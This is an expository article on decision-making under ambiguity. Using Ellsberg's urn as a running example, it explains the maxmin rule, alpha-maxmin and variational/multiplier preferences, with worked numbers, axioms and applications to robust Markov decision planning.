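# Alpha-maxmin, variational preferences and smooth ambiguity: three generalizations of the maxmin rule

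## Unknown probabilities and the maxmin rule

Decision theory studies how to choose among options whose outcomes are uncertain. The standard rule requires a probability for each possible event and a value for each outcome, and it recommends the option with the highest average value. Often nobody knows the probabilities. The maxmin rule, one of the best-known proposals for handling this, uses a set of candidate probabilities and judges each option by its lowest average over that set. Between 2004 and 2006, economists worked out axioms for three models that relax the maxmin rule: variational preferences, the smooth ambiguity model and alpha-maxmin, which was already an old idea.

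### States, acts and mixtures

A *state* is a complete way the world might be, and an *act* assigns an outcome to every state. Taking an umbrella is an act: it leads to one outcome if it rains and to another if it stays dry. *Utility*, written u, is a number for how good an outcome is. If p(s) is the probability of state s, the *expected utility* of an act f is its average utility, with the probabilities as weights:

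E_p[u(f)] = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

The theory also requires *mixtures* of acts. In each state, an equal mixture of f and g gives a fifty-fifty lottery between f's outcome and g's outcome, so its utility is halfway between theirs. Mixing is like splitting a stake across two bets, and it reduces uncertainty when one bet does well exactly where the other does badly.

Under *risk* the decision maker knows the probabilities p, as with a fair die, while under *ambiguity* they are unknown. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) gives the example of John, a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who wants to know his chance of developing heart disease within ten years. Five online calculators, given the same medical figures, produced answers between 25% and 53%.

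The orthodox reply, Bayesianism, is that John should settle on a probability of his own anyway. Its main support is the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem that anyone whose choices obey a short list of plausible axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some single probability. Gilboa and Marinacci object that the axioms do not determine which probability to adopt, and that an arbitrary number is a poor basis for an important decision.

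### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described choices many people make that violate Savage's axioms. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion (Ellsberg used black instead of blue). Someone draws one ball at random. A winning bet is worth 1 unit of utility and a losing bet 0, so a bet's expected utility is its chance of winning.

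| Bet | Red ball | Blue ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Blue" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Red or yellow" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Blue or yellow" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People very often prefer "red" to "blue", and also "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Each time they take the bet whose chance of winning they know. No single probability distribution fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r.

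The two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays, which is nothing on either bet in the first pair and 1 on both bets in the second. Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, an outcome common to two acts should not affect the choice between them. The popular pattern of choices violates this axiom.

Ellsberg collected answers informally, without a controlled experiment. Several people, including Savage, stood by their choices after studying the conflict with the axioms, which is more telling than how many people made those choices. Ellsberg also cited a controlled experiment, published by John Chipman in 1960, whose results favoured Ellsberg's account. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, cite a later experiment by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky with 90 pedestrians in Berkeley, California. The pedestrians would pay an average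 of about $41 for a pair of complementary $100 bets on the temperature in nearby San Francisco, and about $25 for a similar pair on Istanbul. Each pair covered every possible temperature, so beliefs about the weather cannot easily explain the gap.

### The formula and its axioms

A set of probabilities represents what a person knows about the urn: red has 1/3, blue has some b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − b. Philosophers often call such a set a *credal set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member holds one definite probability.

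Plain pessimism about payoffs does not explain the choices. As Ellsberg pointed out, all four bets have the same worst payoff and the same best payoff, so a person who looked only at those would be indifferent throughout. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, took the minimum over expected utilities instead. With C as the set of probabilities, the value of an act f is

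V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], over all p in C,

and the rule is to choose the act with the highest V. For the urn it gives:

| Bet | Range of expected utility | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "Blue" | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| "Red or yellow" | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| "Blue or yellow" | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule produces both of the common preferences, since 1/3 is greater than 0 and 2/3 is greater than 1/3. It can produce this pattern, which no single pessimistic belief would, because the worst case changes with the bet. For "blue" the worst case is an urn with no blue balls, and for "red or yellow" it is an urn with 60 blue balls.

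Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from axioms about choice. Most of these are routine: the decision maker can rank all acts consistently, an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and small changes in the weights of a mixture do not make the ranking jump. Two further axioms distinguish the maxmin rule from expected utility.

Expected utility rests on *independence*, the requirement that mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. The urn shows why someone might reject it. The maxmin rule ranks "red" above "blue", but mixing each half and half with "yellow" reverses the ranking. The mixture of "red" and "yellow" has a maxmin value of 1/6, because there may be no yellow balls, while the mixture of "blue" and "yellow" is worth 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because "yellow" hedges "blue" but not "red".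 *Certainty independence* keeps the requirement only when the third act is a sure outcome, which cannot hedge anything. Under this axiom, mixing an act f with a sure outcome of utility k, with weight λ on the act, changes its value from V(f) to λV(f) + (1 − λ)k, so neither shrinking the stakes nor adding a guaranteed amount changes the ranking of acts.

The *hedging axiom*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. "Blue" and "yellow" are each worth 0 here, and their equal mixture is worth 1/3. The caution comes from this axiom, since someone who judged every act by its *highest* expected utility would satisfy all the other axioms but not this one.

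In the proof, certainty independence and the hedging axiom together make V the minimum of a family of linear functions. Each function is the expected utility under one probability, and C is the set of these probabilities. If the decision maker is not indifferent among all acts, only one closed and convex set fits the choices. If full independence also holds, C contains a single probability and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

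### Two complaints

A maxmin agent ranks acts only by their minimum expected utility. If an act's expected utility lies anywhere from 0.29 to 1, depending on which probability is right, the agent prefers a sure 0.30, because the possible values above 0.29 don't count. In the urn example, the agent would give up the bet on "blue" for any sure gain, however small. Gilboa and Marinacci describe this attitude as "almost paranoid", since the agent chooses as though nature would select the probability out of spite. Ghirardato and colleagues show that, among decision makers who perceive the same set of probabilities and satisfy all the maxmin axioms except perhaps the hedging axiom, the maxmin agent is the most averse to ambiguity.

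A defender can answer that C need not contain every probability that the evidence allows. The axioms produce a set that fits the person's choices, and a bolder person may act on a smaller one. But this answer leads to the other complaint, that the formula does not separate information from caution. Suppose Anna and Ben both bet as though the chance of blue were between 1/6 and 1/2. Anna has looked into the urn and counted at least 15 blue balls and 15 yellow. Ben has seen nothing and is merely less cautious than most people. Both value "blue" at 1/6 and "red or yellow" at 1/2, and no choice among bets on this urn would distinguish them. Likewise, a larger set may reflect less information or more caution, and the formula cannot show which. This matters for predicting behaviour after the information changes, because new evidence about the urn would affect Anna's reasons for her bets but might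 not affect Ben's temperament.

### New evidence and plans

When evidence arrives, a Bayesian revises one probability by Bayes's rule. The natural extension to a set of probabilities, *prior-by-prior updating*, applies the rule to each one separately. Its weakness, Gilboa and Marinacci note, is that it keeps even the probabilities that predicted the evidence badly. The opposite policy keeps only the probabilities under which the evidence was most likely, which is drastic. After learning that one drawn ball was not yellow, an agent who followed it would conclude that the urn holds no yellow balls.

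Prior-by-prior updating can also violate *dynamic consistency*, the property that a plan judged best beforehand is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose the agent must choose between "blue or yellow" and "red or yellow", and someone will reveal whether the ball is yellow before the colour is announced. Beforehand, the agent prefers "blue or yellow", which is worth 2/3, to "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the updated chance of blue runs from 0 to 2/3 and that of red from 1/3 to 1, so "blue or yellow" is now worth 0 and "red or yellow" 1/3, and the agent wants to switch. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, work through the same example with the chance of blue between 1/6 and 1/2 and find the same reversal.

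An agent who foresees the switch has a reason to avoid the news. Hearing it means ending up with "red or yellow", worth 1/3 today, while not hearing it secures 2/3, so the agent would pay up to 1/3 of a unit not to be told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, treat such aversion to information, along with sensitivity to sunk costs, as grounds for doubting that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these effects are trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The urn example partly supports him, since refusing the news is a sensible way to protect a plan from one's own later preferences, but refusing information is still an awkward trait in an agent whose job is to learn.

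Epstein and Schneider proved that an agent who satisfies the maxmin axioms at every stage avoids the conflict, and so is dynamically consistent, exactly when the set of probabilities is *rectangular* and the agent updates it prior by prior. A set is rectangular if combining the chances of the next piece of news from one member with the beliefs that follow each possible piece of news from any other members always gives a member of the set. Under these conditions, the agent can plan backwards from the end, finding the worst case one step at a time, and arrive at the same plan as by taking the worst case over the whole future at once.

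Ellsberg's set is not rectangular. The chance of yellow runs from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red given "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1, but the two are linked because both depend on how many of the 60 balls are blue. A rectangular set must allow every combination of the two. The smallest rectangular set that contains Ellsberg's therefore includes a probability on which red is certain and another on which red has a chance of only 1/9, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. On the enlarged set, the lowest probability of "blue or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. The agent is now consistent, but one of the two preferences that the maxmin rule was meant to explain is reversed.

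Epstein and Schneider accept that drawback for the urn but argue that many other problems do not have it. In their example, a quantity moves up or down by one at each step, and the agent faces new uncertainty about the chance of "up" each time. The resulting set is rectangular from the start. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) stresses that a set is rectangular only relative to what the agent will learn and when. Ellsberg's own set is rectangular if the agent first learns whether the ball is red.

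The same condition, rectangularity, matters for planning by artificial agents. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a partly random environment, and its robust version replaces the known transition probabilities with a set of possible ones. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that without rectangularity, dynamic programming, the usual step-by-step method, does not work for all possible rewards. Rectangularity also changes the problem being solved. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that uncertainty about each transition and uncertainty about a single environment fixed at the outset need not pose the same control problem. If the environment is fixed, an agent that plans for a separate worst case at each step may guard against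 combinations that cannot occur.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) instead proposes updating only a *least favourable* probability, one under which the best available choice yields as little as possible. In the choice between the two two-colour bets, a chance of blue of 1/2 qualifies, since "blue or yellow" then yields 2/3 and the better bet yields at least that under every probability in the set. After "not yellow", the chance of blue becomes 3/5, and the agent keeps to the plan. But the probability to update depends on the options. In the choice between "red" and "blue", only chances of blue of 1/3 or less qualify.

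The three models that relax the maxmin rule keep the same urn and set of probabilities but change how an agent uses the set to choose. Alpha-maxmin replaces the minimum with a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. Variational preferences take the minimum over all probabilities, after adding to the expected utility under each one a term that is larger for less plausible probabilities. The smooth ambiguity model averages the expected utilities under the candidate probabilities, using a concave function that gives extra weight to low ones.

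## Alpha-maxmin: weighing the worst case against the best

With C as the set of probabilities and α as the weight on the worst case, the alpha-maxmin value of an act f is

V(f) = α · min E_p[u(f)] + (1 − α) · max E_p[u(f)], over all p in C.

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 it is *maxmax*, which looks only at the best case. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, trace the rule to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. Hurwicz was concerned with complete ignorance, where only an act's best and worst outcomes matter. The modern rule weights expected utilities instead, which lets it tell the four urn bets apart. With Ellsberg's set, in which the chance of blue runs from 0 to 2/3, it gives:

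| Bet | Range of expected utility | Alpha-maxmin value | Value at α = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "Blue" | 0 to 2/3 | (1 − α) · 2/3 | 1/6 |
| "Red or yellow" | 1/3 to 1 | 1 − α · 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Blue or yellow" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

"Red" beats "blue" when 1/3 is greater than (1 − α) · 2/3, that is, when α > 1/2. "Blue or yellow" beats "red or yellow" under the same condition, so Ellsberg's choices appear exactly when α is above 1/2. Below 1/2 the agent prefers the ambiguous bet in both pairs and dislikes hedging. At α = 1/4, for example, "blue" and "yellow" are worth 1/2 each, but their equal mixture is worth only 1/3. The rule can therefore violate the hedging axiom, although it satisfies the other maxmin axioms. *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (Fan, He and Wu, 2025) cites experiments in which people sought ambiguity when they felt competent or when the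 event was unlikely.

A little weight on the best case also removes the most overcautious maxmin choices. An act whose expected utility lies between 0.29 and 1 is worth 0.36 at α = 0.9, so the agent no longer gives it up for a sure 0.30. But an act's value still depends only on the two extremes. Suppose C consists of three experts' forecasts and all mixtures of them. An act with expected utility 1 under two of the forecasts and 0 under the third gets the same value as an act with expected utility 1 under only one forecast and 0 under the other two.

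The rule requires only the set of priors, α and the utilities. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply it to a planner who divides earthquake protection among buildings without knowing how the collapses depend on one another. Fully protecting two of three buildings means that exactly one collapses. Dividing the protection equally gives each building a 2/3 chance of survival but leaves the total loss uncertain. They show that a planner who prefers the equal division must be willing to accept either ambiguity or risk.

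### Separating perception from attitude

The formula seems to supply what maxmin lacked by representing Anna's information with C and Ben's temperament with α. But an observer has to infer both from choices alone. In 2004, Ghirardato and colleagues published a method that keeps all the maxmin axioms except the hedging axiom.

Their method starts from *unambiguous preference*. An agent unambiguously prefers f to g if the ranking survives mixing both acts with any third act in the same proportion, whatever that proportion is. The maxmin agent's preference for "red" over "blue" fails this test because mixing with "yellow" reverses it. A preference for "red" over a bet that pays only 0.4 on blue passes, because the smaller bet is worth at most 0.27 whatever the urn contains and "red" is worth 1/3. The idea is that if some third act can reverse a ranking by serving as a hedge, the ranking depended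 on ambiguity.

Unambiguous preference satisfies full independence but leaves many pairs of acts unranked. Ghirardato and colleagues prove that it corresponds to exactly one closed and convex set C of probabilities. The agent unambiguously prefers f to g when f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every probability in C. They interpret C as the ambiguity the agent perceives, and a larger C means fewer unambiguous rankings.

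Attitude comes next. An act's value cannot lie below its lowest expected utility over C, because the act would then lose to a sure outcome that is worse under every probability in C. For the same reason it cannot lie above the highest. Any number between two others is a weighted average of them, so each act f has some weight a(f) that satisfies

V(f) = a(f) · min E_p[u(f)] + (1 − a(f)) · max E_p[u(f)].

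So far this is only arithmetic, but the theorem also shows that two acts have the same weight if the probabilities in C have the same order from worst to best for both acts. All bets that pay more on blue than on yellow give the same order, so they have the same weight.

This also explains why maxmin is the most averse attitude for a given C. In Ghirardato and colleagues' comparison, one person is more averse to ambiguity than a second if, whenever the first would accept an act over a sure outcome, the second would too. When both have the same C and the same utilities, the first is more averse exactly when their weight is at least as high as the second's for every act. The maxmin agent's weight is always 1, the highest possible.

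One further axiom makes the varying weight a constant α. It requires indifference between any two acts whose expected utilities have the same minimum and maximum over C. It also forces the two acts in the example of the three experts to have equal value, so anyone who finds that result wrong has a reason to reject the axiom.

Ghirardato and colleagues attach no objective meaning to C. If someone notices that the urn is ambiguous but bets as though it were not, their C has only one member. The researchers' method also attributes every violation of independence to ambiguity, although people violate independence even when probabilities are known.

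### The finite-state objection

Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) showed in *The α-MEU model* that when the number of states is finite, an alpha-maxmin agent satisfies these axioms only if α is 0 or 1, which means the agent follows either maxmin or maxmax. Other values of α are possible with infinitely many states, and the paper gives an example in which the states are the numbers from 0 to 1.

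Suppose Ben, who has seen nothing, treats every chance of blue from 0 to 2/3 as possible and has α = 3/4. When an act pays more on blue than on yellow, the worst case is no blue balls and the best is 60, so weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give blue an effective probability of 1/6. When an act pays more on yellow, blue's effective probability is 1/2. Anna, a maxmin agent who thinks the chance of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2, would use the same two numbers. With finitely many states, Ghirardato and colleagues' C is the smallest closed and convex set that contains all such effective probabilities. Their method therefore assigns Ben the range from 1/6 to 1/2 and a weight of 1, instead of his actual range from 0 to 2/3 and weight of 3/4.

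This difficulty arises whenever α is strictly between 0 and 1. Each effective probability is then a mixture of two different members of the agent's set, so it cannot be a corner of that set. But the corners of the set C that the method recovers are effective probabilities, so C cannot be the agent's set.

The objection defeats the claim that the set in the formula is the one that the agent's unambiguous preferences reveal. Anyone can still pick a set and an α and compute values with the formula. But the failure is serious for a method meant to separate perception from attitude, since the urn and most practical decision problems have finitely many states.

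### What α does not measure

A rearrangement of the formula makes the overlap between Anna and Ben easier to see:

V(f) = (midpoint of f's range) − (α − 1/2) · (length of f's range).

If the set grows so that every act's range doubles in length around the same midpoint, while α − 1/2 halves, no act's value changes. Frick and colleagues prove that, when α is not 1/2 and the set has more than one member, two different pairs of α and C can produce the same choices only through a trade-off of this kind. One can tell from the choices whether α is above or below 1/2, but often not its exact value.

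Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, shows that the values of α that fit an agent's choices always form a closed interval. For the bets that Anna and Ben share, the interval runs from 3/4 to 1, because a smaller α would require a set of priors so wide that the lowest chance of blue would be negative. Estimates of α from experiments have the same problem of non-uniqueness. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, report a best-fitting α just above 1/2 in a three-state problem like Ellsberg's, but maxmin with a narrow set of priors would fit those choices equally well.

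If the two descriptions always led to the same behaviour, choosing between them would be a matter of taste. Frick and colleagues give an example with three states in which they come apart after new evidence. One agent has α = 3/4 and a large set, which consists of the distributions (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) and (1/6, 5/12, 5/12) and everything on the line between them. The other has α = 1 and a smaller set, from (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Every range under the large set is twice as long as under the small one and has the same midpoint, so the agents rank all acts alike. Both then learn that state 3 is not the true one, and update prior by prior. A bet that pays 1 in state 1 fares as follows:

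| | α = 3/4, larger set | α = 1, smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of state 1 before the news | 1/6 to 5/6 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Value of the bet | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of state 1 after the news | 2/7 to 10/11 | 1/2 to 4/5 |
| Value of the bet | about 0.44 | 0.50 |

If someone now offers a sure 0.47 in place of the bet, the first agent takes it and the second does not. Their choices differ because Bayes's rule divides each probability of state 1 by the probability of the news, which varies within each set. It ranges from 7/12 to 11/12 in the larger set and from 2/3 to 5/6 in the smaller. The division shifts the ends of the two ranges for state 1 by different amounts, moving their midpoints from 1/2 to about 0.60 in the larger set and 0.65 in the smaller.

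So α alone does not measure pessimism, and a value of α is meaningful only together with a set of priors. The agent with α = 1 looks more pessimistic than the other, yet values the bet no less before the news and more afterwards. An observer who knows only an agent's earlier choices cannot predict the effect of the news. The problem is smaller for the designer of an artificial agent, who chooses both α and the set.

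### Two repairs

Frick and colleagues address this by observing more than choices. Their agent has two rankings. The *subjective* ranking is complete and describes what the agent picks when forced to choose. The *objective* ranking covers only comparisons the agent regards as uncontroversial, so it may leave many pairs of acts unranked. An experimenter might elicit the objective ranking by charging a small fee for the right to revise a choice later, assuming that nobody pays to revise a choice they regard as obvious.

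The axiom linking the rankings is *security-potential dominance*. An act f is more secure than g if f is uncontroversially better than every sure outcome that g is uncontroversially better than. It has more potential if every sure outcome uncontroversially better than f is also uncontroversially better than g. If f is more secure and has more potential, the agent must choose f over g. Together with standard axioms for each ranking, this yields the alpha-maxmin formula with a unique set of priors and, if the set has more than one member, a unique α, even with finitely many states.

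The second ranking separates Anna from Ben. If they must choose between the bet on "blue" and a sure 0.1, both take the bet, which each values at 1/6. Anna finds the choice uncontroversial because she has counted enough blue balls to put the chance at 1/6 or more. Ben thinks there may be no blue balls, so he would regard the choice as open to dispute. Once this ranking fixes the set of priors, prior-by-prior updating gives one answer, and Frick and colleagues supply an axiom for it. The weakness of the repair is that reports of what seems uncontroversial are harder to collect than choices.

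Hartmann works with choices alone but fixes α in advance, at any value except 1/2. The method uses pairs of *complementary* acts, which hedge each other perfectly. "Blue" and "red or yellow" are such a pair, since their equal mixture is worth 1/2 in every state. From the values of the two acts one can recover the worst case of the first:

min E_p[u("blue")] = [α · V("blue") − (1 − α) · (1 − V("red or yellow"))] / (2α − 1).

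With Ben's values of 1/6 and 1/2 and α = 3/4, the right-hand side is 0, as it should be for someone who thinks there may be no blue balls. Hartmann's two new axioms ensure that the worst cases recovered this way behave like the values of a maxmin agent, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem then gives the set of priors. The method excludes α = 1/2 because the formula would divide by zero.

Under the new axioms, an agent may dislike a hedge between two acts only if they like the corresponding hedge between the acts' complements enough to compensate. Each α has its own list of conditions, and an agent may satisfy several lists at once. So although Hartmann provides the axioms that the formula lacked, they do not distinguish Anna from Ben. Only Frick and colleagues' approach does, because it uses evidence beyond choices.

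### Planning with alpha-maxmin

An agent that plans ahead may also fail to follow its own plan. Suppose there are two urns like Ellsberg's, with nothing known to link their contents, and an agent with α = 3/4 holds a bet that pays 1 if the balls drawn from them are both blue. If the first ball is blue, the agent may exchange the bet for a sure 1/3. Before the first draw, keeping the bet has an expected utility between 0 and 4/9 and is worth 1/9. Planning to exchange it has an expected utility between 0 and 2/9 and is worth 1/18, so the agent plans to keep the bet. But once the first ball is blue, the bet is worth only 1/6, and the agent exchanges it. Rectangularity, which protects a maxmin agent from such reversals, does not prevent this one, because the numbers stay the same even if the set of priors contains every combination of chances for the two draws.

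Fan and colleagues describe two ways around this. One treats the agent's later selves as players in a game and looks for a strategy that none of them wants to abandon. They use it to model a market whose investor does not know the economy's average growth rate. The resulting prices are the same as if the investor believed in one particular growth rate, and the higher α is, the lower that rate. The other, *recursive* approach applies alpha-maxmin to one period at a time, working backwards from the end, so the agent in the urn example plans from the start to exchange the bet. However, α no longer has the meaning it had when the rule was applied to the whole future at once. Under the recursive rule, the bet, if kept, is worth 1/36 instead of 1/9.

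The recursive approach is the one that Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, uses for planning. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the current state. It holds a belief π, a probability distribution over the states, and updates it from noisy signals. Saghafian adds a set of models, each of which gives different probabilities for the transitions and the signals. With t steps left, the value of a belief is

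V_t(π) = max over actions a of { r(π, a) + β · [α · min h(π, a, m) + (1 − α) · max h(π, a, m)] },

where the minimum and maximum inside the brackets run over the models m. Here r is the expected immediate reward, β is a discount factor below 1, and h is the expected value of continuing if m is correct.

The method requires the worst and best models to be chosen afresh at every step, a condition similar to rectangularity. One reason for such conditions is computational. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets of models, so no known method is fast in every case. Under rectangularity, worst-case planning converges as reliably as ordinary planning, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Saghafian proves a similar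 result for every α and for hidden states. Each backward step shrinks the largest gap between any two value estimates by at least the factor β, so repeated steps converge to a single answer.

Ambiguity can still make the problem harder to solve. Standard methods for hidden states rely on the value being a convex function of the belief, with finitely many linear pieces. Saghafian gives an example in which the value is not convex, and proves that it is convex if the worst model for each action does not depend on the belief. This holds, for example, if for each action one model's signals are a noisier version of every other model's.

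Saghafian also bounds the reward the agent can lose by not knowing the true model. The bound falls to zero as the models converge, but it is very loose. With three states, three signals and β = 0.9, the models' probabilities must agree to within about 0.0002 for the bound not to exceed the largest total reward the agent could collect. The bound is also the same for every α, so it gives no reason to prefer one value to another.

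The argument for an intermediate α comes from a simulation with those dimensions, in which a central bank sets inflation targets without observing unemployment directly. Saghafian averaged the loss over 231 starting beliefs and three models, treating each model as equally likely. The loss was lowest at α = 0.7, and values between 0.6 and 0.9 did better than either maxmin or maxmax. This is some evidence against the two extremes, but an ordinary Bayesian who gave each model a probability of 1/3 would, by construction, have the lowest possible average loss on this test.

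Saghafian's agent learns about the hidden state but never about which model is true, and it considers the whole set of models again at each step. *Feeling Optimistic?* (2023) uses the same weighting in a planner that sees the state, though there α is the weight on the best case. For agents that learn while they act, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) states its guarantees for the worst case only. It compares the agent's total reward with the best worst-case reward that the true model allows. An alpha-maxmin version would need a different benchmark, because when α is below 1, an act's value can be higher than its worst case, and if the environment is the worst one in the set, the agent can't earn the difference however much it learns.

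## Variational preferences: a cost for implausible probabilities

The maxmin rule and alpha-maxmin both draw a sharp line around the set of probabilities. A probability just inside the line can decide an act's value, and one just outside counts for nothing. Variational preferences replace the line with a gradual penalty. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, give an act f the value

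V(f) = min { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }, over all probabilities p.

The *cost function* c assigns each p a penalty in units of utility, which is never negative and is 0 for at least one p. The function is convex, so the penalty for a mixture of two probabilities is at most the average of their penalties, weighted as in the mixture. One can picture an opponent, "Nature", who picks p to harm the agent but incurs the penalty c(p).

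If c is 0 on a set C and infinite outside it, the minimum is taken over C alone and the rule is maxmin. If only one probability has a finite cost, the rule is expected utility. A cost can rule out a probability without being infinite. Every bet on the urn pays between 0 and 1, so a cost of 1 is enough to keep a probability from mattering. For this reason, choices determine c uniquely only if the possible utilities have no upper limit or no lower limit. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) shows that if utilities have both limits, there are a smallest and a largest cost function that fit the choices.

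The smallest cost function assigns to each p the largest amount, over all acts f, by which V(f) exceeds E_p[u(f)]. If an agent values a bet at 0.25 and the bet's expected utility under p is 0.18, the cost of p must be at least 0.07.

### Sure amounts and stakes

The axioms are those of the maxmin rule, except that *weak certainty independence* replaces certainty independence. The weaker axiom requires that an agent who prefers a mixture of f with a sure outcome to the same mixture of g still does so when another sure outcome replaces the first and the weights stay the same. Adding a sure amount to both acts therefore never changes their ranking, but scaling the stakes may. In the formula, adding k to every outcome raises the expected utility by k under every p, so V rises by k. Doubling every outcome doubles the expected utilities but leaves the costs unchanged.

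Variational preferences keep the hedging axiom, so the model cannot describe people who seek ambiguity. Between two agents with the same utilities, the one with the lower cost function is more averse to ambiguity. Enlarging a maxmin set lowers the cost function, so a low cost may again reflect either poor information or caution.

Weak certainty independence implies that making people better off by a fixed amount of utility should not change how they feel about ambiguity. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, cite experiments by Baillon and Placido in which roughly 40% of the subjects behaved as the axiom implies. Another 40% became more tolerant of ambiguity as they became better off.

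### The entropy penalty

The best-known cost function comes from the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. Their *multiplier preferences* start from one best guess q and make every other probability costly in proportion to its *relative entropy* from q:

c(p) = θ · R(p‖q), where R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log[p(s)/q(s)].

Relative entropy is 0 when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) describes θ as the agent's degree of trust in q. As θ grows, the rule approaches expected utility under q.

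This cost function is popular because the minimum has an explicit solution:

min { E_p[u(f)] + θ · R(p‖q) } = −θ · log E_q[exp(−u(f)/θ)].

To see why, let Z = E_q[exp(−u(f)/θ)], and let p* be the distribution that gives each state s the probability q(s) · exp(−u(f(s))/θ)/Z. In terms of p*, the expression in braces on the left-hand side equals −θ · log Z + θ · R(p‖p*). Only the last term depends on p, and it reaches its minimum of 0 at p = p*. The worst case is thus a version of q tilted towards bad outcomes, and the agent can compute an act's value without searching for that worst case.

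For the urn, let q give each colour a chance of 1/3. The agent knows that a third of the balls are red, so let any p with a different chance of red have an infinite cost. The identity then applies only to the split between blue and yellow, and "blue" is worth 2/3 of −θ · log[½ · exp(−1/θ) + ½].

| Bet | θ near 0 | θ = 0.25 | θ = 1 | θ very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
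| "Blue" | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| "Red or yellow" | 1/3 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 2/3 |
| "Blue or yellow" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At θ = 1, the worst case for "blue" is a probability of 0.18, which has a cost of 0.07, giving a total value of 0.25. The values are close to those of the maxmin rule when θ is near 0 and approach expected utility under q as θ grows. For every finite θ, the agent makes Ellsberg's choices.

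The agent's ranking also depends on the size of the stakes. At θ = 1 the agent prefers "blue" to a sure 0.2. Multiplying all payoffs by four has the same effect on the ranking as dividing θ by four. "Blue" is then worth 4 × 0.1125 = 0.45, and the agent prefers the sure amount, now 0.8. Such an agent values small bets almost at their expected payoff under the most plausible probabilities and very large bets almost at their worst case, whereas multiplying all payoffs by four doesn't change a maxmin agent's ranking.

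An observer can use this to tell Anna from Ben. Suppose Anna is still a maxmin agent who puts the chance of blue between 1/6 and 1/2, while Ben has an entropy penalty with θ of about 0.41. Both value "blue" at 1/6 and "red or yellow" at 1/2. Doubling the payoffs raises Anna's value for "blue" to 0.33 but Ben's only to 0.19. More generally, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, when utility is unbounded, an agent's unambiguous preferences reveal the set of probabilities with finite cost, apart from boundary points. For Ben this set is the full range from 0 to 2/3, whatever his θ. But the test works only if Ben's caution takes this form, so it would fail if he were a maxmin agent who acts on a smaller set.

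The example depends on fixing the chance of red. If the entropy penalty applies to all three colours, "red" and "blue" have the same value, 0.24 at θ = 1, and both two-colour bets are worth 0.55. Choosing another q does not help, because by the identity the agent ranks these bets like an expected utility maximiser with probability q and utility −exp(−u/θ), and no such agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Strzalecki proves that if at least three events matter to the agent and a continuity condition holds, multiplier preferences are exactly the variational preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's choices violate.

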